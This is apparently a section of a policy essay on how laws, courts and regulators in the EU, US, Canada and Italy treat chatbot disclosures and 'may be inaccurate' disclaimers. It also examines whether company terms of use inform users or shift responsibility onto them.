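Laws on chatbots mostly make companies tell people that they are talking to a machine. Few deal with whether the machine is right.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies whose AI systems talk to people to design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Act's timetable, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. A company could meet it with the words "I'm an AI assistant", without mentioning errors.

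The Act also includes an AI literacy duty, in force since 2 February 2025. As adopted in 2024, it requires companies that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff, and others who operate the systems for them, understand AI well enough. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that governments instead encourage companies to provide AI literacy training. Even the stricter 2024 version doesn't require companies to teach their customers, so a bank doesn't have to train people who ask its chatbot about mortgages.

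The Act does require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to state their systems' level of accuracy in the instructions they give to the organisations that use them. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main high-risk duties, until December 2027 for most of these systems. A general-purpose chatbot answering everyday questions is not normally high-risk, and the instructions go to the organisation rather than to the job applicants.

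The American laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, require repeated reminders.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start, though no more than once a day is needed | If a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and always for users the company knows are minors |
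| Repeated reminders | At least every three hours of continued use, for everyone | At least every three hours for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break |

Neither state's reminder has to mention that the chatbot can be wrong. California also has a narrower law about health care, in force since January 2025. When a clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about their health, the message must disclose this and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it.

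New York legislators have gone furthest towards requiring a warning about errors. S934, a bill introduced in the state Senate in 2025, would require companies to display a conspicuous notice that a generative AI system's output may be inaccurate. The four big chatbots already have such a notice, so the rule would change little for them, though it might make the notice more prominent. It could matter more for smaller products that have none.

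### Disclaimers in courts and with regulators

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer to a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares after his grandmother's death, and the chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. In fact, the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

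The chatbot's answer included a link to the correct policy. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read it, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. A source link can therefore help users without clearing the company of liability. The case doesn't test disclaimers directly, because the airline didn't rely on a warning that the chatbot might be wrong. The chatbot was probably not a language model, since the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

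OpenAI's warnings helped it win *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described Mark Walters, an American radio host, as accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. One reason was that the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, so a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the output as fact.

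That was only one of several reasons. The journalist had the real court documents and soon established that the claim was false. The court also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any harm. The case would be harder if a reader believed a false claim and passed it on, especially since the person defamed would never have agreed to any terms or seen any footer.

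Professionals who rely on a chatbot's errors usually bear the responsibility. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several countries have punished lawyers for filing invented citations, treating these as failures to verify rather than excusable errors by a tool. By May 2026, one public database had catalogued 1,434 cases of AI-invented material in legal proceedings. These lawyers would struggle to argue that they weren't warned, because checking citations was already their job before chatbots existed.

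Regulators can also treat a missing or unclear warning as a breach of consumer law. In June 2025 the Italian competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek. It suspected that DeepSeek didn't tell users clearly and immediately enough that its chatbot could produce false information. The authority closed the case around the start of 2026 without finding that the company had broken the law, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings. The notices became clearer, but users' behaviour probably didn't change much.

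These outcomes fit the view of Blanchard and colleagues that a disclaimer gives an organisation only limited protection. It seems to protect more when the reader had reason to doubt the answer, and less when a business answers customers' questions about its own rules.

### Do disclaimers inform people or move responsibility to them?

In 2023, after a lawyer filed a court brief with six invented citations, many people argued that he should have read ChatGPT's warning. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, answered that the warning was "clearly inadequate", because anyone who had spent time with ChatGPT knew its weaknesses went well beyond what the warning described. In his view, a company that shows users a vague warning and then points to it when something goes wrong shifts responsibility to them without giving them the knowledge they need to handle it.

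The companies' terms of use give this suspicion some support. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), people use ChatGPT's output at their "sole risk" and must evaluate its accuracy before they use or share it. The company limits its total liability to the greater of 100 dollars or what the person paid in the previous 12 months. The limit applies only as far as the law allows, and people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms.

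Microsoft went further in the Copilot terms that took effect in October 2025. It welcomed people to "your personal AI companion" and then stated that Copilot was "for entertainment purposes only" (Microsoft, 2025). It told people not to rely on Copilot for important advice and required them to cover Microsoft's losses from claims arising from their use of it. Yet Microsoft's Transparency Note lists research, product comparison and studying among Copilot's intended uses.

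After people noticed the phrase, Microsoft said it was out of date and needed updating, as ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'* reports. The explanation is credible, because legal wording often stays in place after a product changes. It also shows that nobody had treated the terms as a way to inform users. Someone who took them literally would have stopped using Copilot for most of the things Microsoft advertises.

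But companies' other documents are also evidence of what they intend. Microsoft writes that it designed Copilot's disclosures to help people get the most out of it and to reduce over-reliance. A company that wanted only legal protection would have little reason to write help pages that warn about invented quotations and explain when to check answers. A disclaimer can both inform users and protect the company, and outsiders can't tell from a footer which purpose mattered more.

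There are ordinary reasons to keep the footer short. Phone screens are small, and people tire of warnings that are nearly always irrelevant. Models also change quickly. Google's help page describes Gemini as "continuously evolving," and OpenAI's terms call AI a rapidly evolving field. In the election tests, error rates changed so much that a figure on the screen could have been out of date within months.

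Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, a page of design guidance that uses Gemini's disclaimer as an example, warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users. This advice applies to the footers too. The companies have the conversations and traffic to run such tests far more cheaply than academics can, but their pages for users report no results.

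These reasons explain the footer's short length better than the location of the rest of the information. OpenAI could show its advice about ambiguous questions and recent events when someone asks such a question. The advice would then take up no permanent space and appear rarely enough that users would still notice it. In 2023, Willison called for similar tips inside the chat.

Commercial incentives may account for part of the gap. In one experiment, hedging made people more accurate but less keen to use the system, so a company whose system hedges risks losing customers to one whose system doesn't. Blanchard and colleagues note that the organisation that posts the footer disclaimer also markets the tool, and that presenting the tool as reliable can suppress the skepticism the disclaimer is supposed to raise.

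Consumer law probably adds to this pressure unintentionally. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission began a crackdown on unsupported claims about AI. It required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for marketing its chatbot as the equivalent of a human lawyer without evidence. Such rules protect people from false promises, but they also make specific statements riskier than vague ones. A company that announces "97% of our answers about medicines are right" has to be able to prove it and keep it true through every update, whereas a warning like "ChatGPT can make mistakes" needs no evidence and doesn't go out of date.
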